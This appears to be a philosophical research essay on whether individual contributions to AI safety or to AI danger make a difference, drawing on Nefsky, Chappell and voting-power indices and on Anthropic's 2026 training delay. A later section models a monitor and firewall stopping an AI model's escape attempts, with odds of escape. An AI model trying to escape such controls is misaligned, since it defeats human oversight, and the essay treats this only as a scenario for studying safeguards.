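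The condition has to concern particular people. If each person intended to pour as long as "enough others" did, whoever they were, the rest would carry on without you. The conditional pledge to march in Washington likewise depends only on enough others marching. By contrast, the proposal that each major AI lab should pause if every other major lab does is close to what Fanciullo has in mind. Five labs might be able to keep track of one another's intentions, but a hundred thousand strangers could not, and no organiser would want a march that one person could cancel by dropping out.

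### The demon's referendum

Chappell objects more generally in *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021) that it is incoherent, or at least unmotivated, to think that acts can cause harm together if no additional act makes any difference. Even if an unnecessary act can be part of the cause of something good, he sees little or no value in that.

He argues for this in *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* (2015), which replies to the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Goldman holds that everyone who votes for a winning party is partly responsible for its victory, and that this gives people a reason to vote for good parties. Chappell imagines a demon who will destroy the world unless at least 50 people vote against it, and who will torture one puppy for each of those votes. You know that 50 people have already voted to save the world. Chappell thinks you obviously shouldn't add another vote.

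Chappell changes the case so that contributing only requires you to give up a lollipop, since one might say that torturing a puppy is bad enough to outweigh the value of contributing. If each unnecessary contribution had even a tiny fraction of the enormous value of saving the world, it would easily outweigh a lollipop. Since it doesn't, he concludes that unnecessary contributions have practically no value.

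This is a strong reply to Goldman, but Nefsky can agree with it. Once 50 votes are in, the world is safe and another vote is superfluous by her test.

A different version of the referendum is a harder case for her. Suppose nobody has voted yet, and a hundred other voters have agreed to follow the toss of a coin. If it lands heads, they will all vote to save the world, and if tails, none will. Your vote can't change the result, and casting it would cause a puppy to be tortured. Yet the result is still open and the world could end for lack of votes, so your vote passes her test and has a 50 percent chance of helping.

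If the hundred voters instead each toss their own coin, your vote has about an 8 percent chance of saving the world, and you should obviously cast it. Your chance of helping has risen only from 50 to 62 percent, which can hardly explain why voting is now urgent when it was pointless before.

The hundred voters who share a coin are like the single large machine, and the helping account needs the same addition to handle both cases. But when the others decide separately and nobody knows how many will contribute, a person usually has some chance of making a difference. Most people in AI safety are in this position. Chappell's objection is therefore a problem for one explanation of why they should join, but it doesn't show that they have no reason to.

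In *When is Inefficacy Objectionable*, Chappell says that if we truly can't secure a good outcome, a moral theory is not flawed for implying that we needn't bother.

### Cooperating with whoever is willing

Chappell prefers a view he takes from the philosopher Donald Regan, whose *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* appeared in 1980. As Chappell summarises it, people should be willing to coordinate with others who are willing too, and achieve the best results they can together. If the others aren't willing, there is no point in acting as though they were.

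Suppose sixty researchers are willing to cooperate, and a promising project on hidden aims can use only forty of them. On Regan's view, the other twenty should work on something else. If being part of a success were valuable in itself, all sixty would have a reason to join the project. Regan's view also counts against doing your part in a plan that nobody else is following, such as going to a protest alone after everyone else has pulled out.

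This is sensible advice for groups that can talk to each other, but it doesn't fully answer the original puzzle. Suppose 9,000 willing people in the desert agree to pour. If one pint makes no difference to anybody's thirst, a plan in which only 8,999 of them pour is just as good. The 9,000th person can be willing to cooperate and still ask what adding their pint would achieve.

### Making a good outcome more secure

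Gunnemyr and Touborg (2022) argue in *Reasons for action* that you have a reason to do something if it makes a good outcome more secure. Roughly, an outcome is more secure when more people would have had to act differently to prevent it.

In their example, you and Suzy are engineers at a nuclear power plant. You both notice a fault and press separate safety buttons at the same moment. Either button alone would have shut the reactor down, so neither of you made a difference to the outcome. But with both buttons pressed, two people would have had to act differently for the disaster to happen, whereas only one would have had to if Suzy alone had pressed hers.

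The account also covers efforts that fail. You and two other people own boats on a lake, and the lake's ecosystem will collapse if at least two of you use a toxic paint. All three of you use it. If you had used safe paint, the ecosystem would still have collapsed, but it would have been closer to surviving, because only one of the other owners would have had to choose differently, rather than both.

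In the desert, suppose 6,000 others pour and we say that 9,000 pints relieve the men's thirst. Your pint reduces the number of further pints needed from 3,000 to 2,999. There is no exact number of pints at which thirst ends, but your pint brings the men one step closer to relief whichever number we choose, just as an aeroplane can fly towards a cloud that has no sharp edge. If 200,000 signatures on the Statement on Superintelligence would persuade a government to act, and the statement has 134,015, one more reduces the shortfall from 65,985 to 65,984.

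The same counting helps with Fanciullo's machines. As long as 9,999 pints are enough, the men's relief depends on one thing, the large machine, whether or not you pour, so your pint makes relief no more secure. With 9,999 small machines, your pint makes relief more secure only if we consider what each machine might do as well as what people might choose. Gunnemyr and Touborg think this explains why people are unsure about the case.

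Gunnemyr and Touborg also object to Nefsky's account. Suppose you and Sally are on a game show, on opposite sides of a wall, and you each win a million dollars if you both raise a hand or both keep your hands down. You both raise a hand and win. Nefsky's account implies that you also had a reason to keep your hand down, because Sally might have kept hers down too. On the security account you had no such reason, because Sally in fact raised her hand, so keeping yours down would have lost the money. Nefsky could reply that you had as much reason to do one as the other, because you had no idea beforehand what Sally would do. But that reply concerns what you knew, and Gunnemyr and Touborg are asking what you had reason to do given all the facts.

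A campaigner may have to choose between two AI bills that will both fail if their supporters split between them. The security account implies, plausibly, that the campaigner has a reason to back whichever bill the others are backing.

### What the extra security is worth

Gunnemyr and Touborg don't say how strong these reasons are. Adding one signature is a single step whether 65,985 are missing or only two, but it is worth far more effort when only two are missing. Their conclusion that each boat owner had a reason to use the safe paint also depends on the principle that if everyone does what they have objective reason to do, the best available outcome will follow. Someone who thinks that people can do badly together without anyone acting against their reasons won't be persuaded by this principle.

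Frank Hindriks has criticised a principle about duties based on Gunnemyr and Touborg's account. According to the summary on PhilPeople, he thinks the principle is too flexible and goes wrong when people are firmly unwilling to act. If the other two boat owners are certain to use the toxic paint, being one step closer to saving the lake seems worth nothing. Gunnemyr and Touborg replied in 2024. Their account of reasons is flexible, since it can give either answer in the case of the 9,999 machines, depending on which possibilities we include.

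In Chappell's puppy case, suppose you know that Suzy is pressing her button and that pressing yours will get a puppy tortured. If Suzy's button might jam, you should still press yours, because it could prevent a disaster. But if her button is certain to work, yours adds no protection, and it is hard to see why you should press it. Extra security is valuable mainly because people are rarely that certain of success, so its value comes largely from the chance that it will make a difference.

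The security account therefore improves on Nefsky's test, but it gives little support to someone who knows for certain the result will be the same. It gives more support to someone who expects the same result but could be wrong, such as a researcher who repeats another team's tests.

### Taking part in a group

Other philosophers accept that a contribution may be useless and look for a different kind of reason to make it. As Nefsky explains Christopher Kutz's view, you take part in what a group does if you act intending to do your part in a shared project. You can then say "We did it" along with the others, even if you made no difference. In one of Kutz's examples, you fetch drinks from the car while a friend spreads a picnic blanket over some flowers and ruins them. Kutz thinks you may owe the gardener some response because the picnic was a joint project, even though you did nothing wrong.

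Nefsky argues that views of this kind face one of two problems. The superfluity problem is that the proposed reason works only if the act is useful. If pouring a pint does nothing to relieve the men's thirst, it is hard to see how pouring it could be your part in relieving that thirst. Kutz can reply that you do your part by expressing support for the project. He then faces the disconnect problem, because you could express your support equally well by wearing a T-shirt with a slogan, so the proposed reason isn't a reason to pour.

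In 2020, Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren tried to avoid both problems. On their view, you take part by adding to the quantity that produces the outcome, such as the water in the cart, whatever you intend. If the group benefits people, you have a reason to take part.

Nefsky tests this on the vending machine case, where the third walker's quarter is too little to buy the starving hikers another granola bar. On Wieland and van Oeveren's view, the walker has a moral reason to put the quarter in, because doing so would make the walker a participant in feeding the hikers. But the quarter wouldn't feed anyone. Nefsky compares putting it in to a fourth person with no money asking to hold the bars for a moment before the hikers get them, which would also make that person involved without helping the hikers.

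She also finds the disconnect problem here. If any addition to the water makes you a participant, you could pour in one drop and keep the rest of your pint. You could even keep the whole pint and rock the cart slightly before it leaves for the desert. Wieland and van Oeveren can reply that rocking the cart adds no water. But if the added water is useless, they need to explain why adding it is a better way to take part than rocking the cart.

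Nefsky's own account has to meet this standard too, and Asker argues that it fails a condition based on the disconnect problem. But Nefsky can say that a pint makes more progress than a drop and that rocking the cart makes none. Someone who accepts that all three are useless can't say this.

Wieland later proposed that the reason to take part grows stronger as the group becomes more likely to succeed. By that standard, you would have the strongest reason to join a protest whose demands the government was already certain to meet. This seems backwards if the point of joining is to get the demands met.

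Being part of a group can make useful work more meaningful, but it doesn't make useless work worth doing. Someone who joins a march that might still persuade legislators can truthfully say that they are doing their part. If the legislators have already passed the bill, joining the march doesn't help. Similarly, a researcher who runs useful tests for a safety team takes part in its work, while one who only sits in on its meetings does not.

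### Doing a fair share

Nefsky presents Garrett Cullity as appealing to fairness. If a group ought to prevent some harm and its members are working to do so, it is unfair to leave the work to them, so you should do your share whether or not it makes a difference.

Glover had doubts about using fairness in this way. Suppose eight people are travelling in a car that has to be pushed uphill, and six can manage it. If two sit and watch, the others have to push harder, which is unfair. Voting is different, because nobody has to vote harder if you stay at home. Cullity can answer that you act unfairly if you enjoy a benefit that others have given up for the common cause, even if you don't make their work harder.

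Nefsky accepts that answer but finds a more basic problem. She imagines that one of the people pushing the car, Small, has the muscles of a two-year-old. However hard he pushes, the car goes no faster and the others' work gets no easier. It makes little sense to say that pushing is Small's fair share of the work, because his pushing contributes nothing to it. If he can do something else that is useful, fairness may require him to do that.

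If the unfairness lies in keeping your water when others have given up theirs, you could remove it just as well by pouring your pint on the ground. Cullity's view is also little help in deciding who should begin, since it is hardly unfair to do nothing when nobody else is acting.

A person who stays at home while friends give up their Saturdays to protest may well be acting unfairly. But if the protest can't achieve anything, the person could give up just as much by sitting in a car park all Saturday. So fairness is a reason to attend only if attending is a useful share of the work.

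If you decline a post on a safety team and it stays empty, the others may have to work longer hours, as in Glover's example of the car. If another good applicant takes it, nobody has to work harder because you declined. So fairness is a better reason not to leave a short-handed team without warning than it is to join a fully staffed one.

### Expressing concern

Wieland has also suggested that people should join beneficial groups because of what joining expresses about them. Nefsky replies that an act usually expresses concern because it could be useful. The walker who keeps a quarter that can't buy any food shows no lack of concern for the hikers. Appeals to virtue face a similar objection. Giving away water that will help nobody looks wasteful rather than generous, so a virtuous person might well keep it.

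Protests are unusual because they work by expressing something. Wearing a T-shirt does nothing for a man dying of thirst, but ten thousand people in matching T-shirts outside a legislature may affect how its members vote. Expressing concern in this way is a useful contribution, so it avoids the disconnect problem. Wearing the T-shirt alone at home expresses the same concern, but it is no more useful than rocking the cart because the message reaches no one.

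Solidarity can also be a reason to attend a protest that has no hope of success, because it matters to the other protesters, who may be frightened and glad of the company. But this is a reason to support them rather than to help prevent the catastrophe, and having dinner with them might support them just as well.

Expressing concern about AI is a much weaker reason to join a safety team. A researcher could express that concern by writing an article in an evening, without spending forty hours a week on evaluations. But if the evaluations are useful, doing them for years shows far more concern than writing the article would.

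Nefsky expects the other reasons to work this way once an act could help. Keeping your pint can then be selfish, and letting others do all the pouring can be unfair. A campaigner might be able to spend an evening writing to legislators alone or, just as usefully, phoning them with a local group that is short of volunteers. Fairness and the value of taking part are good reasons to choose the group.

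## Whether causing and preventing have the same structure

Nefsky's reply to the no-difference argument gives a researcher a reason to join a safety team. If helping to cause a catastrophe has the same structure as helping to prevent one, the reply also undermines the excuse of an engineer who builds more capable AI systems and says that their contribution makes no difference.

### From contributing to refraining

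Nefsky's test concerns how an outcome might fail to happen, and it takes for granted that the act could be among the causes if the outcome does happen. Written out in full, it has two conditions. Contributing to the danger, for example by training a more powerful system, can help cause a catastrophe if and only if:

1. there might be no catastrophe, at least partly because too few people contribute;
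2. there might be a catastrophe, at least partly because enough people contribute.

To get the conditions for preventing a catastrophe by refraining, replace "contributing" with "refraining" and "catastrophe" with "no catastrophe". Refraining can help prevent a catastrophe if and only if:

1. there might be a catastrophe, at least partly because too few people refrain;
2. there might be no catastrophe, at least partly because enough people refrain.

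If everyone either contributes or refrains, too few people refrain exactly when enough contribute. The two lists therefore describe the same two possibilities in opposite order, so refraining passes the test whenever contributing does.

Suppose a dangerous project needs at least 60 of a company's 100 engineers. The project fails if 41 of them refuse, because only 59 are left. In general, if *q* out of *n* people have to contribute to cause an outcome, *n* − *q* + 1 have to refrain to prevent it.

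An engineer on this project can't consistently say that refusing to work on it could help stop it but that working on it couldn't help it succeed. On Nefsky's account, the excuse "it's happening anyway" works if the speaker means it literally, because another contribution and another refusal are both superfluous if the catastrophe is certain whatever anyone does. An engineer who expects the catastrophe but thinks refusals might still prevent it can't use this excuse.

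The symmetry between causing and preventing holds even when someone else would take the engineer's place, as with Glover's weapons scientist. Accepting or declining the job leaves the number of researchers unchanged, and both choices pass Nefsky's test if the research could still fail for lack of scientists.

### Why active prevention is different

Refraining from building dangerous systems keeps the danger from growing, while active prevention, such as safety research, adds protection against it. Swapping the words in Nefsky's test turns "building dangerous systems" into "not building dangerous systems", but not into "doing safety research". So even if building a system could help cause a catastrophe, it doesn't follow that safety research could help prevent one.

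Suppose that a catastrophe will follow if enough developers train systems above a certain size, and that nobody can find a safeguard in time. Training such a system could help cause the catastrophe, and declining to train one could help prevent it. Spending a year looking for the safeguard would be superfluous, because the search could not succeed.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose thieves have stolen a dangerous model and put thousands of copies online. Making another copy would add nothing to the danger, so declining to make one would not help. But hospitals and power companies might still have time to fix the flaws in their computers that the model could exploit, which could help prevent a catastrophe.

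Refraining also has a limit that active prevention doesn't, because a company can't train fewer than zero models. Most people have never trained a model, so apart from small steps such as cancelling a chatbot subscription, they have almost nothing to refrain from. For them, helping to prevent a catastrophe nearly always means campaigning, voting or doing safety work.

Active prevention does have a counterpart of its own, which is failing to do it. If safety research could help prevent a catastrophe, the same swap of words suggests that leaving it undone could help cause one. This would apply to a great many people, including every dentist who could have retrained as a safety researcher. A defender of Nefsky could reply that a dentist's choice of career is not part of the cause of a catastrophe, but would then need to explain which failures to act are. (Whether failing to prevent harm is as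 bad as doing it is a separate, moral question.)

### Five developers

Two kinds of act can have the same structure without being equally powerful. Suppose five developers could each build a dangerous system. The world could contain one such system but not two, so a catastrophe follows if at least two developers go ahead. At least four have to refrain to prevent it.

The smallest groups that can cause the catastrophe are the ten pairs: AB, AC, AD, AE, BC, BD, BE, CD, CE and DE. The smallest groups that can prevent it are the five groups of four: ABCD, ABCE, ABDE, ACDE and BCDE.

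Game theorists would treat this as a voting game. They call any group a coalition, even if its members have never agreed on anything, and a coalition wins if it is large enough to bring about the result. *The inverse problem for power distributions in committees* (Kurz 2014) describes many ways to measure a member's power in such a game, including two that the sociologist James Coleman proposed. A member's power to initiate is the share of losing coalitions that it could turn into winning ones by joining. Its power to prevent is the share of winning coalitions that it could turn into losing ones by leaving.

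Here, "winning" means causing a catastrophe, which takes at least two developers. There are 32 possible combinations of developers who go ahead, including the one where nobody does. That combination doesn't win, and neither do the five with only one developer. Developer A can turn four of these six into winning combinations by joining B, C, D or E, so A's power to initiate is 4/6, or 67 percent.

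The other 26 combinations cause a catastrophe. Developer A can prevent it by withdrawing in only four of them (AB, AC, AD and AE), because in the rest at least two developers would still go ahead. Its power to prevent is therefore 4/26, or about 15 percent.

In 16 of the 26 catastrophic combinations, at least three developers go ahead, and each of them can truthfully say that the catastrophe would have happened without it. Among the six safe combinations, a developer can truthfully say that its restraint made no difference only in the one where all five refrain. Developers who add to a catastrophe can therefore make the no-difference argument much more often than developers whose restraint has prevented one.

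This inequality comes from the low threshold. The table shows one developer's power for each number that would have to go ahead.

| Developers needed to cause a catastrophe | Developers needed to prevent it by refraining | Power to initiate | Power to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 31 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 26 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 of 26 | 4 of 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 of 31 | 1 of 1 |

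If a catastrophe could happen only through the actions of all five developers, any one of them could prevent it alone. But an AI catastrophe probably requires only a few developers, since one careless company might be enough.

New developers make prevention even harder. If a sixth developer appears, two are still enough to cause the catastrophe, but five have to refrain to prevent it. With ten developers, nine would have to refrain.

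### Measures that come out equal

Other measures give a developer the same power to cause the catastrophe as to prevent it. One is the Banzhaf index, the share of the others' possible combinations of choices in which a developer is decisive. The other four developers can make 16 combinations of choices, and A is decisive in the four where exactly one of them goes ahead, so A's index is 4/16, or 25 percent.

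The index for preventing the catastrophe is the same as the index for causing it because both count the same four situations. For example, if B goes ahead while C, D and E refrain, A can either go ahead, completing a pair that causes the catastrophe, or refrain, completing a group of four that prevents it.

Game theorists call the game of preventing an outcome the dual of the game of causing it. A group wins the dual if it can stop everyone outside it from winning the original game (Abe 2026, *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games*). Coleman's indices of the power to initiate and to prevent action use the same four decisive situations as the Banzhaf index, but divide by the number of losing and winning coalitions respectively, and these numbers differ greatly here. The two indices swap values in the dual, so A's power to initiate prevention is 4/26.

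The Shapley–Shubik index measures how often each member turns a losing group into a winning one, across every possible order in which the members could join. The developer who does this is always second in the catastrophe game and fourth in the prevention game. Reversing an order of five moves the second developer to fourth, so every order in which A completes a catastrophe matches one in which A completes its prevention.

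The five developers are interchangeable, so each would have a Shapley–Shubik index of one fifth in both the causing game and the preventing game. The indices also match when one developer is larger. Suppose a catastrophe follows if a large developer and at least one of two small ones go ahead. To prevent it, either the large developer or both small ones have to refrain. The large developer has an index of two thirds in both games, and each small one has an index of one sixth. *Representation-Compatible Power Indices* (2015) confirms that the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices are the same for every game of this type and its dual.

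Some measures assign different amounts of power to causing an outcome and preventing it. The Johnston index divides the credit for each winning coalition among the members it can't do without. On this index, by Kurz's figures, the large developer has two thirds of the power to cause the catastrophe but three quarters of the power to prevent it. Abe makes equal power in a game and its dual one of five assumptions, and shows that only the Shapley–Shubik index satisfies all five. The claim that causing and preventing involve equal power therefore depends partly on the choice of measure.

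The choice matters for Nefsky's account. Suppose each of the other four developers goes ahead with a probability of 50 percent.

| | If A goes ahead | If A refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that A makes a difference | 25% | 25% |
| Chance that A helps to cause the catastrophe | 94% | None |
| Chance that A helps to prevent the catastrophe | None | 31% |

A company that goes ahead helps cause a catastrophe if at least one other company also goes ahead, which is very likely, whereas a company that refrains helps prevent a catastrophe only if at least three others also refrain.

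If the strength of a reason were proportional to the chance of helping, A's reason not to help cause the catastrophe would be three times as strong as its reason to help prevent it. But A would act on both reasons by refraining. A defender could reply that these are two separate reasons, or that Nefsky never says strength depends only on the chance of helping. Even so, this counts in favour of Nye and colleagues' measure, the chance of making a difference, which is 25 percent however A describes its choice.

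### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described Amodei's announcement as the second part of a September essay that called for slower AI development. The delay is a rare example of a leading developer holding back when no law required it to.

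Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's reasons. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and Amodei said no safety incident prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

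The effect on the danger looks much smaller. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. Much of the work that leads to more capable models could continue because Anthropic did not stop its other research.

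A two-day delay can still pass Nefsky's test, because slowing down could help prevent a catastrophe if it might happen partly because developers moved too fast. The delay could even have a noticeable expected benefit. If a full year's delay would cut the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and every day helped equally, two and a half days would cut it by about 700 in a million. The 10 points are only an assumption, and a delay might do nothing if nobody used the time well.

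Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that if the company kept doing this while AI was speeding up its own development, the waits would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A short pause with every new model could therefore achieve more than one longer pause. Gould and Bostock still consider the effect modest, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

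In the example with five developers, one company's restraint prevents a catastrophe only if three others also refrain. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development deliberately. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that reducing the risk that far would probably require international agreement.

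In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, but hopes that one company's good practices will spread to others. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He is describing his own company's strategy, so this isn't independent evidence.

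Even a little influence of this kind could matter more than the restraint itself. Suppose each of the other four developers has a 90 percent chance of going ahead. If A refrains, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is only 0.4 percent. If A's example also lowers that 90 percent to 70 percent, the chance of avoiding it rises to 8.4 percent.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post questioned whether the delay was restraint, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably expose such a pretence. If the first commenter is right, Anthropic contributed as much to the danger as it would have without the announcement.

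The delay also combined refraining with active prevention. Another commenter said Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Their work could help prevent a catastrophe even if the delay itself achieved nothing, for instance because other companies used the six weeks to catch up.

### Causing something not to happen

It is harder to say what caused a catastrophe not to happen than what caused a fire, because there is no scene to inspect. A common approach is to ask what would have happened otherwise. On the philosopher David Lewis's theory, one event causes another if a chain of dependence connects them. In a simple case, this means the second event would not have happened without the first.

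*The non-occurrence of events* (McDonnell, 2019) examines what "without the first" should mean. Suzy throws a heavy red ball at a wine bottle and breaks it. If we imagine that she threw a green ball instead, her actual throw did not happen but the bottle still broke, which would wrongly suggest that her throw was not a cause. Lewis's solution was to imagine the throw removed completely, with nothing like it in its place.

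McDonnell argues that the effect needs a different standard. Removing Suzy's throw leaves some things about the bottle unchanged, such as the shape of its base. It is enough that the bottle doesn't break, because the breaking is the feature we care about.

The same approach works for many cases of prevention, although McDonnell does not discuss absences as causes or effects. Suppose an inspector finds a fault in an AI system and the company cancels its release. To find out whether the inspection prevented a catastrophe, we should imagine no inspection at all, rather than the same test run a minute later, since the company would still have cancelled after a later test. If, without the inspection, the company would have released the system and it would have caused a catastrophe by 2040, the inspection is part of the reason there was no catastrophe.

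When a developer refrains, the cause is an absence. Some philosophers deny that absences can cause anything. If they are right, refraining can't be part of the cause of there being no catastrophe, so contributing and refraining are not symmetrical. But they would have to say that four developers who decided not to build dangerous systems did nothing to cause the world's survival, even though it depended on them. They could still say that the world survived *because* the four refrained, as long as "because" can give an explanation without naming a cause. The two conditions for helping are stated only in terms of "because", so on this reading contributing and refraining would still be symmetrical.

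### The catcher and the wall

Asking what would have happened otherwise gives misleading answers when there is a backup. If a second inspector would have found the same fault, the catastrophe would not have happened even without the first inspection, so by this test the first inspector did not prevent it. But the second inspector never looked at the system, and it would be strange to say that neither of them prevented anything.

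Suppose Suzy's ball breaks a bottle just before a second ball would have. Without her throw, the bottle would have broken a moment later. For ordinary causes like this, philosophers standardly reply that one could call the later breaking a different event. Lewis rejected this reply because it produces far too many causes. A dog barking several streets away might change the breaking very slightly, and would then count as a cause of it.

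With prevention, the reply isn't even available, because the absence of a catastrophe doesn't happen at a particular moment. The world can be equally free of catastrophe throughout whichever inspection takes place, and the only difference is how the danger ended.

The philosopher John Collins made a pair of such cases well known. In the first, someone catches a ball flying towards a window, but a brick wall between the catcher and the window would have stopped it anyway. Many people hesitate to say that the catcher saved the window. In the second, another person stands ready to catch the ball in place of the wall. People are then more willing to give the first catcher credit, even if the second would in fact have caught the ball. Collins suggests that this is because we can easily imagine a person missing a catch, but find it far-fetched that the wall would fail to stop the ball.

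On Nefsky's account, the catch in front of the wall was superfluous, like the extra coins in the parking meter, because the window was never in danger. With a second catcher instead of a wall, the window might still have broken for lack of a catch. If the second catcher drops one ball in ten, the first catch removes a 10 percent chance of a broken window.

Some of today's AI safeguards may resemble the catcher in front of the wall. If a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe even without safeguards, as METR thought was true of Anthropic's, a monitor that stops it from misbehaving may prevent a smaller accident but doesn't prevent a catastrophe. A monitor that isn't needed to prevent a catastrophe with this year's model could still be essential with next year's, and the work of building it could help even now.

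### Safeguards that nobody needed

Developers often use several safeguards in case one fails. Suppose a company has a monitor that checks every command its model gives, and a firewall meant to stop the model from copying itself to outside computers. The monitor stops 90 percent of escape attempts, and the firewall stops 90 percent of those that get past the monitor. Any attempt that gets past both leads to a catastrophe.

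If the model makes one attempt and the monitor stops it, the firewall didn't help, because it took no part in stopping that attempt. The engineers still had good reason to build it. When they did, a catastrophe might have happened for lack of it, so their work passed Nefsky's test. Similarly, a skydiver is right to carry a reserve parachute even if it stays in its pack.

In the same example, measuring a contribution by its chance of helping would undervalue the firewall. The monitor has a 90 percent chance of stopping the attempt, while the firewall has only a 9 percent chance, because it acts only if the monitor has failed. Yet either safeguard alone would stop 90 percent of attempts, and both together stop 99 percent, so adding either one to the other reduces the risk by 9 percentage points. If the company could run the firewall's check first, the two safeguards' chances of helping would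 swap, but the model would be no more or less likely to escape. The engineers who build the later safeguard therefore have just as much reason to do their work well as those who build the earlier one.

A safeguard that seems wasteful when judged by one attempt may be needed over many. If the model makes twenty attempts, and each safeguard succeeds or fails independently on each one, the monitor alone has only a 12 percent chance of stopping all of them. Adding the firewall raises that to 82 percent.

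A safeguard that never stops an attempt can still help by deterring attempts. A model that recognises the firewall might not try to escape, just as a burglar might avoid a house with a good lock. The firewall would then be part of the reason for the model's restraint, but the engineers might never find out, because its records would be just as empty if escape had never been one of the model's goals.

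Two safeguards can also stop the same attempt together, like the two safety buttons at the nuclear plant. If two reviewers block a risky command at the same moment, both helped, as long as each might have missed the danger. If one of them could not have missed it, the other's review was unnecessary.

An unused safeguard can even make things worse. Suppose the firewall stops 80 percent of the attempts that reach it, but the monitoring team trusts it and becomes careless, so the monitor stops 40 percent of attempts instead of 90. An attempt then has a 12 percent chance of succeeding, up from 10 percent with the careful monitor alone.

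## Whether reasons not to harm and reasons to prevent are alike

On Nefsky's account, an engineer's work can help cause a catastrophe exactly when refusing to do it could help prevent one. The account doesn't establish how much each act matters morally. Most people think taking part in a killing is worse than failing to join a rescue. If they are right, a researcher may have less reason to join a safety team than an engineer has to stop building dangerous systems, even though both choices could help prevent a catastrophe.

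### When the outcome is already settled

In Certain Water, Nefsky's variant of the desert case, the men's relief is guaranteed. A perfectly reliable machine waits until everyone who wants to pour has done so, and then fills the rest of the cart. If you pour your pint, the men will drink it, but if you don't, the machine will add a pint instead. Your pint is superfluous by Nefsky's test, and she has no clear intuition that you should pour it.

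Nefsky reacts differently to Parfit's case Harmless Torturers. A thousand people each turn a dial that raises the voltage applied to a thousand victims, by too little for any victim to notice. Together they cause terrible pain. Suppose you are the last of the thousand, and the victims will suffer the full harm whatever you do. Turning your dial is as superfluous as pouring your pint, yet she finds it intuitive that you have at least some moral reason not to turn it.

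Other differences between the two cases might explain her reactions. Pouring means giving up your water, while leaving the dial alone means giving up nothing. Some readers will also suspect that the last notch does hurt a little. Nefsky's example of an overdetermined shooter avoids that suspicion. A is about to shoot B with a bullet that will be enough to kill. If C fires at the same moment, B will suffer no more than from A's bullet alone, but C still seems to have a reason not to fire.

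It seems wrong to join a killing that will succeed without you, but only pointless to join a rescue that would succeed anyway. The rescue case closest to such a killing is the nuclear plant with two safety buttons. If Suzy is already pressing a button that is certain to work, you have no apparent reason to press yours, even if it takes no effort.

The reason not to join a killing can't simply be a reason not to add to whatever does the harm. In another of Nefsky's cases, Locks, Austin Powers, who can't swim, is wading in a canal while Dr. Evil and a henchman open the locks to drown him. You get into the water to try to save him. Your body raises the water level slightly, but not enough to affect Powers. Nefsky denies that this gives you any moral reason to stay out. The last torturer's notch makes no difference to the outcome either, so if turning the dial is wrong, it can't be because of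 the amount it adds. A more plausible explanation is that the torturer, unlike the swimmer, knowingly joins in what the others are doing to the victims.

### George's job offer

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a case closer to working life in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, jobs are scarce, and his wife has to go out to work, which puts a strain on the family that is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses the job, it will certainly go to someone without his scruples, who would probably advance the research faster.

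Williams thinks that utilitarians, who judge acts by how much happiness they produce, must find it obvious that George should take the job. He doubts that it is obvious, or even right. Their reasoning leaves out the idea that people have a special responsibility for their own actions that they don't have for the actions of others.

Nefsky groups George with the shooter, as someone who seems to have a strong reason not to take part in harm that will happen anyway. But it is less certain in George's case that the harm will happen whatever he does. If he refuses, a rival will do the research, but the weapons may never kill anyone. If the research could still fail for lack of scientists, refusing passes Nefsky's test, as it did for Glover's weapons scientist. To rule out any chance that refusing would help, we have to add that the weapons will do the same harm whoever works on them, and however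 many people do. Many people would still think that George had a reason to refuse.

One might object that this reason is self-indulgent, because it protects only George's conscience. Williams discusses the objection mainly in connection with Jim, a traveller who can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth himself. He answers that Jim's reluctance is more than an unpleasant feeling, because it expresses the thought that shooting would be wrong. Calling Jim squeamish doesn't show that this thought is mistaken. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't show that the thought is correct, or how much it should count against nineteen lives.

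### Nefsky's two problems

Nefsky says that the shooter and George raise a different problem from the one she is trying to solve, which is the problem of collective impact. Her problem is to explain why people have reason not to act in ways that together cause harm they could still avoid. The other problem is to explain why anyone has reason not to be a cause of harm, or not to associate themselves with its cause, when the harm is inevitable. This second problem can arise with two gunmen as easily as with a thousand torturers. She thinks many philosophers confuse the two problems, and that a single solution probably won't work for both.

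If we separate the problems, reasons not to harm and reasons to prevent are still alike in one way. Once an outcome is settled, an act can't help to bring it about, so neither kind of reason can come from helping. C's bullet can't help to kill B, and your pint can't help to relieve the men. C's reason not to fire must therefore come from something else.

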